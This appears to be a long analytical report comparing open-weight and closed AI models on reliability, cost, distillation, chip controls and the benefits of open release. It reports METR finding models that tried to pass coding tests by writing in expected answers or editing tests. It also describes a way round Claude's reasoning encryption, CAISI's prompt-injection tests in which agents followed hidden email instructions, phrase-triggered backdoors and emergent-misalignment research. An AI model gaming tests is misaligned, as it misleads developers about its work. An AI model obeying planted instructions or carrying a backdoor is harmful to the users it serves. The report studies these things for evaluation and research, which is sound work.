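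Reliability matters more the longer a task runs. Suppose a job has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 37% of such jobs, while one at 99.5% finishes 61%. Real agents can correct some of their mistakes, so the effect is usually weaker. But a difference too small to see on short tasks can still determine whether a long one succeeds.

METR also looked for runs where a model tried to pass a test without doing the work, for instance by writing in the expected answers or editing the test. It found 15 such attempts by the updated R1 in 1,048 runs, and two by the original. None earned full marks, but a developer who relied on the tests and didn't read the code might still miss such an attempt.

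The forum user louismegatron argues that low reliability matters less when a model is cheap, because users can run it twice. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n, so two attempts at 50% each give 75%. Using METR's older data, louismegatron calculates that Chinese models run twice could match the leading American models of the time and still cost less.

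The formula requires the attempts to be independent, and METR's results for GPT-5 show that they aren't. On tasks near its time horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If the mixed tasks succeed half the time, a single attempt at a random task succeeds 50% of the time, but two attempts raise that only to 58%, not the 75% the formula gives. A third of the tasks would remain undone however many attempts it made. The user also needs a way to tell which attempt worked, which takes a lot of work without good tests.

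### What a finished task costs

Prices per token are a poor guide to the cost of coding work, because models use different numbers of tokens and fail at different rates. Artificial Analysis (2026) therefore measures the average cost of a task from its Intelligence Index, which covers coding among other things. In July 2026 the costs were:

- DeepSeek V4 Pro, $0.04
- GLM-5.2, $0.32
- Kimi K3, $0.94
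- GPT-5.6 Sol, $1.04
- Claude Opus 4.8, $1.80

The first three are open models. K3 was hardly cheaper than GPT-5.6 Sol, so being open doesn't by itself make a strong model cheap. K3 looks even more expensive on a newer version of the index. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 vs Claude Sonnet 5* puts it at $2.00 a task, against $0.51 for Claude Sonnet 5 at its lowest effort setting. But K3 scored 44, while Sonnet 5 scored only 38 even at its highest setting. K3.1 Pro's lower prices, $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, should reduce the cost per task. Willison notes that GPT-6.1 Sol has the same prices.

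These figures count failed attempts as well as successes. The cost of a finished task is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. Suppose GLM-5.2 completes 50% of a company's tasks and Opus 4.8 completes 60%. At the July costs, a finished task costs $0.64 with GLM-5.2 and $3.00 with Opus. If checking each attempt also takes $10 worth of an engineer's time, the totals become $20.64 with GLM-5.2 and $19.67 with Opus, which makes the closed model slightly cheaper. The success rates are invented, but the calculation shows why companies with expensive engineers may pay far more per token for a slightly better model. The cheap model is much more attractive where tests can check the work automatically.

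### What developers prefer

Code Arena, a public leaderboard, measures preference more directly than a benchmark does. People ask for a web page or small application, see what two anonymous models produce and vote for the better one. In late April 2026, Kimi K2.6 ranked sixth of 67 models on Code Arena's web-development list, 36 rating points below the leader, Opus 4.7. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means voters would prefer Opus 4.7 in about 55% of direct comparisons. GLM-5.2 reached second place in June, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*.

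People who vote on web pages by looking at them see little difference between the best open and closed models. They don't have to maintain the code, so their votes are weak evidence of how well the models handle large projects.

People who use these models all day may be less convinced that open-weight models have caught up. Cloutier and colleagues preferred Fable 5 to K3 for daily work, though partly because of Anthropic's products rather than the model itself. Enthusiasm on social media is weaker evidence, and Franzen reports allegations that influencers were paid to promote K3.1 Pro on X.

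Comparisons that rely on tests may also hide differences that matter in practice. The software vendor Latitude ran five closed models through 410 coding tasks. When the models had tests to run, all five fixed every bug, and they differed mainly in cost and speed. But when they had to diagnose one bug without tests, both GPT-5.6 models found it every time, while the Claude models mostly failed. Benchmarks with automatic checks may miss a similar difference between open and closed models.

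Even the closed models do much worse in daily work than their benchmarks suggest. Faisal describes an analysis by author and investor Ramez Naam, who used internal data published by Google DeepMind and OpenAI. At an 80% success rate, Naam put the horizon for real tasks at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives about 5 and 11 hours, which is 33 and 41 times as long. If real work is this much harder than test tasks, two models with equal scores could still differ considerably in real use, and either could be the better one.

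### AI research tasks

Coding ability matters for AI safety partly because AI developers use it to build better AI. PostTrainBench is the closest thing to a test of open models on such work. It gives an agent one data-centre chip and ten hours to train a small language model to do better on a given benchmark. The small model starts with only basic training. GLM-5.2 led all models, including closed ones, on PostTrainBench in June 2026, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*.

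This result is striking for an open model because the task is a real part of AI development. But it is only one test, and its goal is a number the agent can check as it works. Open models do best on this kind of task. METR's 2025 evaluation of the DeepSeek and Qwen models also included research-engineering tasks, but it combined them with other software tasks into a single time horizon.

Choosing what to research is harder to score. For its November 2026 update, METR asked models to design AI evaluations for its own research and had its staff grade the proposals. Faisal reports that none was good enough to use. Claude Opus 5.5 came closest, at "borderline above the bar"; a year earlier, every model had been clearly below it. Faisal gives no result for an open model. K3.1 Pro's equal score on Terminal-Bench is weak evidence of how it would do, because Terminal-Bench tests whether a model's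 work passes a script, not whether a researcher would find its idea worth pursuing.

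## How do open-weight developers catch up, and what holds them back?

Most open-weight developers trail the frontier by only months, although some have a tenth of the leaders' computing power or less. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Followers make up much of this difference by copying, since a result is cheaper to reach once somebody else has reached it. But copying narrows the gap only if it helps followers more than leaders, and most kinds of copying help both.

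### What followers learn from others

Developers of open models usually publish technical reports along with the weights. DeepSeek's reports introduced GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that needs less compute, and MLA, which reduces the memory a model needs for long texts. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* traces parts of K3's design to Moonshot's earlier Kimi Linear, including the unusual omission of the numbers that mark each token's position in the text. OpenAI and Anthropic can read these reports too, so published methods do little to help open developers catch up.

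When a closed company announces a result, it also shows its rivals that the result is possible. DeepSeek, for example, published R1 only four months after OpenAI introduced reasoning models. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth of the computation of OpenAI's o1, though the figure for o1 is a guess. The essay also cites AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Within seven months of its release, a small academic team that knew only the outline of its design had built a similar program, which scored 80.3% on a standard measure, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2.

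Followers can also hire people who know how the leaders work, but competition for staff probably favours the leaders, who pay more. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese researchers who move to American institutions also stay there.

Finally, a developer can start from somebody else's open weights and skip the most expensive part of training. Fortune (2026) reported that the coding company Cursor used Kimi to help build its Composer 2 agent, and that the American start-up Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model. This spreads one open developer's progress to others quickly, but it doesn't bring the best open model closer to the closed ones.

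### Waiting for training to get cheaper

As algorithms and data improve, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls. A developer with a small budget can therefore match an old frontier model just by waiting. If its budget stays fixed, the wait is:

lag in years = log(ratio of computing power) / log(yearly gain in efficiency)

Estimates of the yearly gain run from about threefold to well over tenfold. With a tenth of the leader's computing power, a follower would be 25 months behind at a threefold gain and 12 months behind at a tenfold gain. The measured lags are mostly shorter, partly because followers' budgets have grown. Followers have probably also found a way to reduce the computing power they need that the leaders don't have, most likely distillation. If it cuts that need to a quarter, the leader's effective advantage falls from tenfold to 2.5-fold, and the lags fall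 to 10 months and 5 months, which is roughly what evaluators find.

### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A developer that wants to distil a closed model through its API would do roughly the following:

1. Collect a large number of prompts, such as programming tasks.
2. Send them to the teacher and save its answers, with its reasoning if possible.
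3. Discard the bad answers, for example code that fails its tests.
4. Fine-tune the student on the rest, adjusting its weights so that each token of the teacher's answer becomes more likely.

In distillation as originally defined, the student model learns from the probabilities the teacher model assigns to every possible next token. These contain more information than the answer alone, but API customers generally see only the text. The teacher can also write new tasks or grade the student's attempts at them.

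Distillation takes little compute because the teacher model can already solve problems that the student rarely can. A student that solves a certain kind of problem once in 1,000 attempts would need about that many attempts to find one success to learn from by trial and error. A teacher that solves the problem half the time supplies a correct answer in about two attempts, and the student learns from every step of it.

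Distillation can require little data. DeepSeek distilled R1 into several of Alibaba's Qwen models with 800,000 examples of around 5,000 tokens each, or about 4 billion tokens. At the $50 per million output tokens that Anthropic charged for Fable 5, that much text would cost about $200,000.

### What distillation transfers poorly

Small models trained on a larger model's answers perform much worse than the larger model. Epoch AI lists R1's scores beside those of the Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers. Sizes are in billions of weights used for each token.

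| Model | Size | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH | GPQA (expert science questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| | 14 | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| | 7 | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| | 1.5 | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student keeps most of R1's score on MATH but less than half of its score on the other two tests. A developer that reported only MATH could make distillation look far more effective than it is. Distilled models may also be weak on knowledge that the training prompts did not cover. OpenAI's "mini" models, which Epoch AI treats as distilled from larger ones, often do worse on tests of factual recall, although voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only 56% of the time.

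Distillation is also a poor way to teach a model to recover from its own mistakes, which differ from the teacher's. A model needs this skill to work on a computer for hours. Distillation gives followers a better starting point, but they still need expensive, large-scale reinforcement learning. Epoch AI roughly estimates that distillation reduces the computation needed severalfold, which is less than the tenfold reduction that would cancel the leaders' advantage.

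### The accusations against Chinese developers

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it said the companies went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. In June it wrote to two US senators with a similar accusation against operators linked to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. In July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote on X that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3.

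| Date | Accuser | Accused | Alleged exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Anthropic | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 |
| | | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million |
| | | MiniMax | Over 13 million |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Operators linked to Alibaba | Over 28.8 million |
| July 2026 | Kratsios | Moonshot | No figure |

If an exchange averages 10,000 tokens, as Nathan Lambert has suggested, MiniMax collected more than 100 billion tokens, which he thinks could meaningfully improve a model. DeepSeek collected about 1.5 billion, less than half of what it used to distil R1 into Qwen. Some of DeepSeek's requests may have been especially useful, though, because Anthropic says they had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning.

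The Alibaba figures also show why this is hard to stop. The 28.8 million conversations, spread over 25,000 accounts and 45 days, average about 26 per account per day, which is normal for a busy customer. Anthropic instead looks for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods and thousands of near-identical prompts aimed at one skill.

Anthropic said it had identified the companies with "high confidence" from internet addresses and data attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also said that MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. These claims are specific, but the announcement contains no logs for outsiders to examine. Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion, since it supports export controls and argues that distillation makes them look less effective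 than they are.

Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had built "a sophisticated internal platform" that switched between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection, according to Nextgov's *White House accuses Chinese AI developer of IP theft* (2026). He published no evidence, as The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3* pointed out, and Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had learned from GPT models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

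Within a week, China's Ministry of Commerce replied in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) that the accusations lacked "any actual evidence" and applied a double standard, because many American companies had distilled Chinese models. It also argued that Chinese models come out too soon after American ones for distillation to explain them. That argument is weaker than it sounds, since a developer with its training pipeline ready could distill a new American model within weeks.

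The timing limits how much Fable can have contributed to K3. Fable 5 had been on public sale for only 37 days when Moonshot launched K3, and Fable was offline for part of that time. Unless Moonshot had earlier access, it could have used Fable's answers in the last stages of training but hardly for most of it. Moonshot could have used older Claude models for much longer. Lambert judged from K3's quality that distillation from closed models had helped "at most to a relatively small degree" and credited Moonshot's work on data, algorithms and tools.

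Outsiders can test whether one model was trained on another's outputs by comparing the words and phrases each overuses. DeepSeek seems, from such comparisons, to have moved from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Google's. But the web contains a lot of AI-written text, so a model can pick up another's phrasing without its developer ever querying that model. Some people have even suggested that Anthropic's models learned from DeepSeek's.

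### Did filtered answers leave K3 weak at hacking?

K3 did much worse at writing exploits, programs that attack a flaw in other software, than its general scores would suggest. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that training on Claude's answers could explain the gap. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so those answers would include plenty of ordinary programming but very little exploit work, and a model trained on them would be weaker at exploits as a result.

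Other hypotheses also fit the facts. K3 did badly on FrontierMath too, and no classifier blocks mathematics. K3 may be weaker at the hardest tasks of every kind, or Moonshot may have spent little effort on training it to hack. A better test would be to look at an open model whose developer had no access to Claude's answers. If that model's abilities were equally uneven, filtering would be a less likely cause.

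### Hiding the reasoning and withholding the model

Closed developers can make distillation harder by withholding the most useful outputs. Anthropic encrypts the reasoning Claude produces before it answers, and the customer's software sends the encrypted blocks back with each new message. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes how a user could get around the encryption by editing the earlier part of a conversation to make Claude decrypt its reasoning and print it.

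Anthropic's API now checks whether earlier messages in a conversation have been changed, and if they have, it returns an error or drops the reasoning. The check applies to all API accounts on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but on several slightly older models it applies only to accounts created since August 31, 2026. On some models, only the account that produced the reasoning or a linked account can read it, so a developer who loses an account can't easily continue from saved transcripts. Some honest customers also have to change their software now, because they edit long conversations to save tokens.

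Such measures may work. Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion weights, in November 2026 but missed the date. A person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This is one anonymous account, and a model four times the size of its predecessor could be late for many reasons.

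The most complete defence against distillation is not to sell the model. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for months before the public could buy Fable 5, and nobody could distil the model on a large scale in the meantime. A company gives up revenue by withholding a model, so it can't withhold every model for long.

### Computing power and chip controls

Developers need chips for much more than the final training run. AI companies, including MiniMax and Z.ai, spend most of their computing budget on experiments. Those two companies still have to experiment when they copy a published idea, because it has to work at their scale and with their data. Some methods also save more computing power when the training run is larger, which helps the leaders most.

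The United States bars sales of Nvidia's best chips to Chinese companies, but those companies have been able to rent them in other countries. Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had used Nvidia's GB300 chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". Schwartz reported in *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies’ Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations* that the Commerce Department had opened a formal investigation into Chinese firms' access to such chips. According to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, by mid-October the government had not added any developer to its Entity List, which restricts trade with the companies on it, over the distillation accusations.

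A US rule that took effect on November 19 directly restricts the renting of chips. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. That is far more than K3 needs to run (Hyperstack used 32), but few for training a model of that size. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

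According to the people who spoke about Z.ai's delay, Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses overseas computing entirely. That alone would increase the average lag, because the lag grows between releases. K3.1 Pro was about two months behind at release on Raschka's scale. If every Moonshot model started two months behind and no other open developer did better, the lag would average five months with releases six months apart and eight months with releases a year apart.

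Chinese companies have other options, including smuggled chips and Chinese-made ones. Z.ai already has a data centre that runs only on Chinese chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that shutting China out pushes it to build its own chips. Z.ai also looks for more efficient model designs. In November it released GLM-5.4, based on an existing model with 750 billion weights, and said the new model performed like models three or four times as large.

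### Practice, users and money

Reinforcement learning costs more as tasks get longer. A model that works on a program for three hours may get a single reward at the end, and the developer has to pay for the whole attempt. The developer also needs many realistic tasks, each with a computer for the model to use and a reliable way to score the result. K3.1 Pro's gains over K3 show that an open-weight developer can do this training well when a script can check the answer.

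Feedback from real users is harder for open-weight developers to get. When a programmer works with Claude Code, Anthropic can learn which changes the programmer keeps and where the work goes wrong. Interconnects calls this the first technical area where closed labs can clearly dominate, perhaps by training directly on user feedback. Open-weight developers miss most of this feedback because other companies host their models. Moonshot and Z.ai don't see the conversations that run through those hosts. Fireworks alone handles over 40 trillion tokens a day, according to Cloutier and colleagues.

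This may be one reason K3's benchmark scores differ from people's experience of it. MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* reported that Moonshot admitted "a noticeable gap in user experience" compared with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

All of this costs money, and the leaders earn far more. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion in August 2026, while Fortune reported just over $200 million for Moonshot, less than 1/300 of that. Moonshot raised $2 billion from investors in May, so it doesn't yet depend on sales, but investors will eventually want to see revenue.

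### Will the gap widen?

Epoch AI thinks the gap between American and Chinese models is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because American companies are building enormous data centres while export controls hold Chinese companies back. It is less sure about the longer run, when China may make enough good chips of its own. Z.ai's Tang Jie has said that the gap may be "actually widening". Lambert expects American closed labs to "clearly draw ahead", but was surprised that their much larger budgets hadn't already produced a growing lead.

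Using AI to do AI research could add to that lead. A company with more chips and better models can run more automated researchers, so a fixed difference in computing power could produce a growing difference in model ability. In April, Epoch AI described the gains from automated research as perhaps noticeable but not decisive. By November, METR was reporting rapid improvement in the skills that matter for this research.

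The main evidence for a stable gap is the record so far. The leading closed developers have had far more computing power for years, yet Epoch AI measured an average lag of only four months in early 2026. Each new technique that put closed models ahead has become common knowledge within a year. According to Interconnects, open models may keep up best in coding, because public code is plentiful and computers can check the results.

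Lambert also thinks that changes in distillation, including new regulation, won't determine the balance. The account of Z.ai's delay suggests otherwise, and the models released in 2027 should help settle the question. If the next large models from Z.ai and Moonshot arrive late, or trail by a year on held-out tests, that would suggest the gap is widening. If they arrive roughly on time and trail by no more than about six months, the case for a stable gap would be much stronger. It will be hard to separate the effects of the chip rule from those of the tighter protection of Claude's reasoning, because the two came within three months of each other.

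American open-weight developers can partly limit how far open models fall behind, since the chip rule doesn't restrict them and some can distil models they own, as Meta did for Muse Glimmer. Amazon's Ergo was about six months behind the frontier when Amazon released it. If Amazon keeps releasing open-weight models that are no further behind, the best open model will be within about six months of the frontier at each Amazon release, even if every Chinese developer falls further behind.

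## What are the benefits of open release?

Open-weight models have lowered the price of AI and given customers and researchers kinds of control that an API doesn't offer. The evidence for these benefits is fairly good, though the best-known figure is for savings nobody has made yet. The largest claimed benefit, that open weights stop a few companies from controlling AI, is plausible but much harder to test.

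### Lower prices through competing hosts

In 2025, customers could buy Claude Sonnet 4 from five providers, all at the same price, presumably because Anthropic set it. The open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 was available from 16 providers, which competed on price and speed. A provider that charges much more than its rivals for an open model loses customers, because they can get the same model elsewhere.

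Both examples come from *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025), the most detailed study of what open models save their users. Nagle and Yue combined benchmark scores with OpenRouter's daily prices and token counts from May to September 2025. OpenRouter handles just under 1% of the world market for language-model APIs.

Open models cost an average of $0.23 per million tokens, 87% less than the $1.86 for closed models, and scored about 90% as high on the science test GPQA. Yet closed models processed about 80% of the tokens and earned 96% of the revenue. Among models with similar prices and scores, the open ones were used 63% to 88% less, although this result was not statistically significant in some versions of the analysis.

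The economists then simulated what would happen if customers chose by price and score alone:

1. For each week from June to August 2025, they took every closed model in use and looked for an open model that scored higher on a given benchmark and cost less.
2. If there was one, they moved all of the closed model's use to it. GPT-4.1, for example, cost $2.00 per million tokens and scored 67% on GPQA, while a Qwen model cost $0.18 and scored 75%.
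3. They added up the savings, and repeated the exercise with four benchmarks and three rules for choosing among suitable open models.

Spending fell by 57% to 80%, with a median of 70.6%. Applying the median to an estimated world market of $35.1 billion gives savings of $24.8 billion for 2025.

Nagle and Yue also ran the comparison in reverse. They estimated that users of open models would have paid only $0.35 billion to $1.23 billion more if they had switched to the cheapest closed model that was at least as good. This is closer to what open models saved people in 2025, but it is probably too low, because it assumes that closed developers would have charged the same without open competitors and it leaves out models that companies run themselves.

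The $24.8 billion estimate is probably too high. As Eastwood points out in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, it doesn't subtract the cost of switching. A benchmark can also miss qualities that customers pay for. The calculation compares prices per token, so if the open replacements used twice as many tokens for the same work, the median saving could shrink from 71% to 41%. Nagle also has an interest in the subject as chief economist of the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software.

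Open weights don't guarantee the lowest price. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares the cost of running every test in Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. It was $2,437 for Kimi K3 and $712 for GLM-5.2, both open, but $640 for xAI's closed Grok 4.5. Claude Fable 5 was the most expensive at $5,631. According to *The Price of Progress* (2025), open models are strongest in the cheap and middle range, and closed models at the top.

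### How widely people use open models

Since Nagle and Yue's study, OpenRouter customers have moved to open models on a large scale. Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, estimated weekly use in trillions of tokens, with a separate count for the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

| Week beginning | All models | Closed models of the four companies | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
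| January 20, 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| January 19, 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| July 20, 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

Almost all of the shift happened in the first half of 2026. The four companies' closed models still processed nearly 40 times as many tokens as in January 2025, because the market grew so fast. The other 77% is probably mostly open models, though it includes some closed models from other developers. In July the seven models with the most traffic all had open weights, according to NeuronFeed's summary of a report by Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox.

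OpenRouter attracts people who like to switch between models, so its figures overstate the shift in the wider market. They also measure tokens rather than spending. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion OpenRouter tokens, found that people used closed models for high-value tasks and open models for high-volume, cheaper ones.

The hosting company Fireworks (2026) reported that it was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day, up from 15 trillion a year earlier. That is almost five times the traffic of OpenRouter and twice what OpenAI's API handled at the end of March, according to Cloutier and colleagues. OpenAI's volume has presumably grown since. Fireworks put its annualised revenue at just over $1 billion, which works out at about 7 cents per million tokens.

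The September 2026 edition of Mozilla's report found the best open model three points behind the closed leader on the Intelligence Index, at 60% of the price. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* notes that Mozilla campaigns for open models and that its chief technology officer called the report partly advocacy. SlashData ran the report's survey of 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications. More of them used open models (79%) than closed ones (71%), but fewer had put open models into a finished product (51%, against 63% for closed models).

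Among large companies, 73% had a closed model in production, compared with 54% of small ones. The share with an open model barely changed with company size. SlashData concludes that the obstacle to using open models can't be money or expertise, since large companies have more of both. A likelier reason is that large companies want a supplier they can hold liable, and a downloaded model comes with no such supplier and no guarantee of uptime or security.

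### Keeping the data and the model

Mozilla reported in July that cost and privacy were surveyed developers' main reasons for choosing a model. A company that hosts a model itself keeps its data private, but Nagle says many companies wrongly believe that using an open model makes their data public. Others confuse using a Chinese model with using a Chinese host. Chinese law can require a Chinese company to hand over the data it holds, but a hospital in Ohio that runs Alibaba's Qwen on its own machines sends no data to Alibaba.

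Medicine is an obvious use for open models. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) tested models on decisions about cancer treatment. The open GLM-5.1 scored 0.325 and cost $3.73, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.372 and cost $20.68. Serious failures were rarer among a group of cautious open models, at 4% to 8%, than among the boldest closed ones, at about 21%. A hospital that chose an open model for privacy would give up some quality, but apparently not safety. The open models' caution also made them less decisive, which is a drawback for a patient who needs treatment.

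Most organisations cannot host the largest models privately because of the hardware they require. Mozilla distinguishes the "open frontier" from the "deployable open frontier" for this reason. A company that rents K3 from a host has to trust that host with its data, much as it would have to trust OpenAI.

Holding the weights also protects a customer from changes made by the supplier. A closed developer can change a model's behaviour, raise its price or retire it, and a government can force a developer to withdraw a model overnight, as happened with two Anthropic models in June 2026. A downloaded model stays available and behaves the same until the customer changes it. This stability matters most to companies that have spent months testing a model for one purpose, or that need a regulator's approval for each change.

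The drawback is that a downloaded model does not improve on its own. Its knowledge stops at the date of its training data, so the company using it has to connect it to search or to its own databases, and find and fix any faults. Closed developers include all of this in the product they sell. Taboga argues that customers buy the whole service, of which the weights are only one part.

### Adapting a model to one job

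Much of a general model's capacity goes to things a given customer never needs. An insurer that only wants to sort claims can fine-tune a small open model on its past decisions and may get equally good results for much less money. Fireworks says 95% of the tokens it processes come from models that customers have specialised in some way, and names Uber, Shopify and Geico among those customers. It sells tools for specialising models and doesn't say how much a model must be changed to count, but even a much lower figure would mean that adaptation is a common reason for using open weights.

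Researchers use the same method for languages that the large developers neglect. AI Singapore, a national research programme, has built its SEA-LION models for Southeast Asian languages by further training Llama, Gemma and Qwen models.

Several companies that build agents have told Lambert they want small, fast models that excel at one repetitive task. He thinks open developers mostly fail to supply these and instead compete on popular benchmarks with very large models. Lambert expects the greatest effects of open models to come slowly, through basic research and through adoption outside the richest countries, where people will usually choose between free apps such as ChatGPT and open weights.

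### Research that needs the weights

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) concludes that closed models are generally unsuitable for research that evaluates models, compares them or explains how they work. Their developers disclose too little for a researcher to know what produced a result. If a developer retires a model, nobody can repeat experiments that used it.

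Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, has the clearest need for weights. One example is research on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, may start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, using Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba. They fine-tuned the model until it misbehaved, recorded the numbers passing between its layers, and calculated how these differed on average between harmful and harmless answers. When they removed that difference while the model was running, most of the harmful behaviour disappeared. The same correction worked on versions they had fine-tuned on different data, which suggests that the different kinds of bad training had a common effect inside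 the model.

An outsider could not have done this through an ordinary API, but a developer can allow it without publishing the weights. Under structured access, which the researcher Toby Shevlane described in 2022, the developer keeps the weights on its own machines and lets approved people do more with the model than customers can. They might read its internal numbers, fine-tune it or test it without its safeguards. The British and American evaluators who test closed models with the safeguards off already have this kind of access.

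Structured access seems adequate for a planned test by a trusted body. It works less well for exploratory research, because the developer decides who gets access, can see what they are working on, and can withdraw access if it dislikes the findings. A doctoral student with an unusual idea is unlikely to get approval, but can download an open-weight model such as Qwen without it.

However, Qwen2.5-14B has only 1/200 as many weights as K3. Much interpretability research uses models of about this size because they are cheap to experiment on, so this work would continue even if developers stopped publishing the weights of their strongest models. The main loss would be research on abilities and faults that appear only in strong models.

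Having only the weights also limits what researchers can learn about a model. Mozilla counted 16 notable open releases, and none came with the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Without that information, researchers can't reproduce a model, check whether it was trained on a benchmark's answers, or find out which documents gave it a particular bias.

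### Faults in a downloaded model

Running a model privately protects a user's data, but it doesn't change the behavior the developer trained into the model. In a September 2025 evaluation of three DeepSeek models, CAISI hid malicious instructions in the material that agents were working on, such as an email telling them to send out the user's password. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents built on the American models. In another test, the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many Chinese government narratives as the American models did, counting only those CAISI considered inaccurate or misleading.

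The second result calls for some caution because CAISI has an institutional interest and someone had to decide which statements were misleading. The first is easier to define and more worrying for a business, because an agent that follows strangers' instructions can do damage on any server. Newer models may resist such instructions better, but users should still test for this because many hosts and private installations add no protection.

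A deliberate backdoor would be harder to find. A developer could train a model to write safe code except when the prompt contains a certain phrase, and ordinary tests would miss the backdoor unless they happened to include that phrase. Researchers can search for such triggers more easily if they have the weights, but no known method can show that a large model has none. Closed models can have backdoors too, and their users have even less chance of finding them.

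### Power in fewer hands

If AI comes to do a large part of the work in offices, laboratories and governments, and three or four companies own every model good enough to do it, those companies could set the price of that work, refuse customers they dislike and influence what billions of people read. A government that wanted to control AI would only have to control those companies. Law and competition might restrain them, but both work slowly. A good open-weight model limits their power at once, because anyone they mistreat can use it instead. Even if few people use it, the companies have to treat customers better because those customers could switch. Nobody can recall the weights after release, so this protection doesn't depend on the goodwill of any company or government.

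Many people in the industry hold some version of this view. In July, days after K3 appeared, more than 200 companies and organisations signed Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It warns that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure" and "leaves critical technology in the hands of a few providers". Zuckerberg makes a similar case in calling for a balance of power. Lambert extends the argument to countries. He thinks open models are probably the only way for them to start building AI they control.

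Most of the signatories would also profit from more open models. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia sell the computing power these models need, and many of the smaller companies host them or build products on them. OpenAI's signature is a little more persuasive because the company mainly sells closed models, but signing didn't oblige it to publish anything.

The four American companies' falling share of OpenRouter traffic supports the argument, but revenue supports it much less. Fireworks, one of the largest hosts of open models, earns about a sixty-fifth of what Anthropic does. Taboga expects open weights to move profits around the industry more than to spread them widely, because the companies that own data centres, customer relationships and private data keep those advantages when a model becomes free. Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers within days of launching K3 because it lacked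 the capacity to serve them. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026, and cheaper models may leave it with more power than before.

The supply of open models is also concentrated, because only a handful of companies can afford to train one near the frontier, and any of them can stop releasing them. The models already published would remain available, but would protect people less each month as closed models improved. Open weights are therefore a good defence against a company that abuses a lead of a few months, but a poor one if that lead keeps growing.

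Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had never sought a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). He disputes the signatories' claim that wide access will help defenders keep up with attackers. In its statement, Anthropic argues that a capable model might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly, while a defence would take years. The signatories want power spread widely enough that nobody can dominate, but Amodei worries that some people who receive it will use it to kill.

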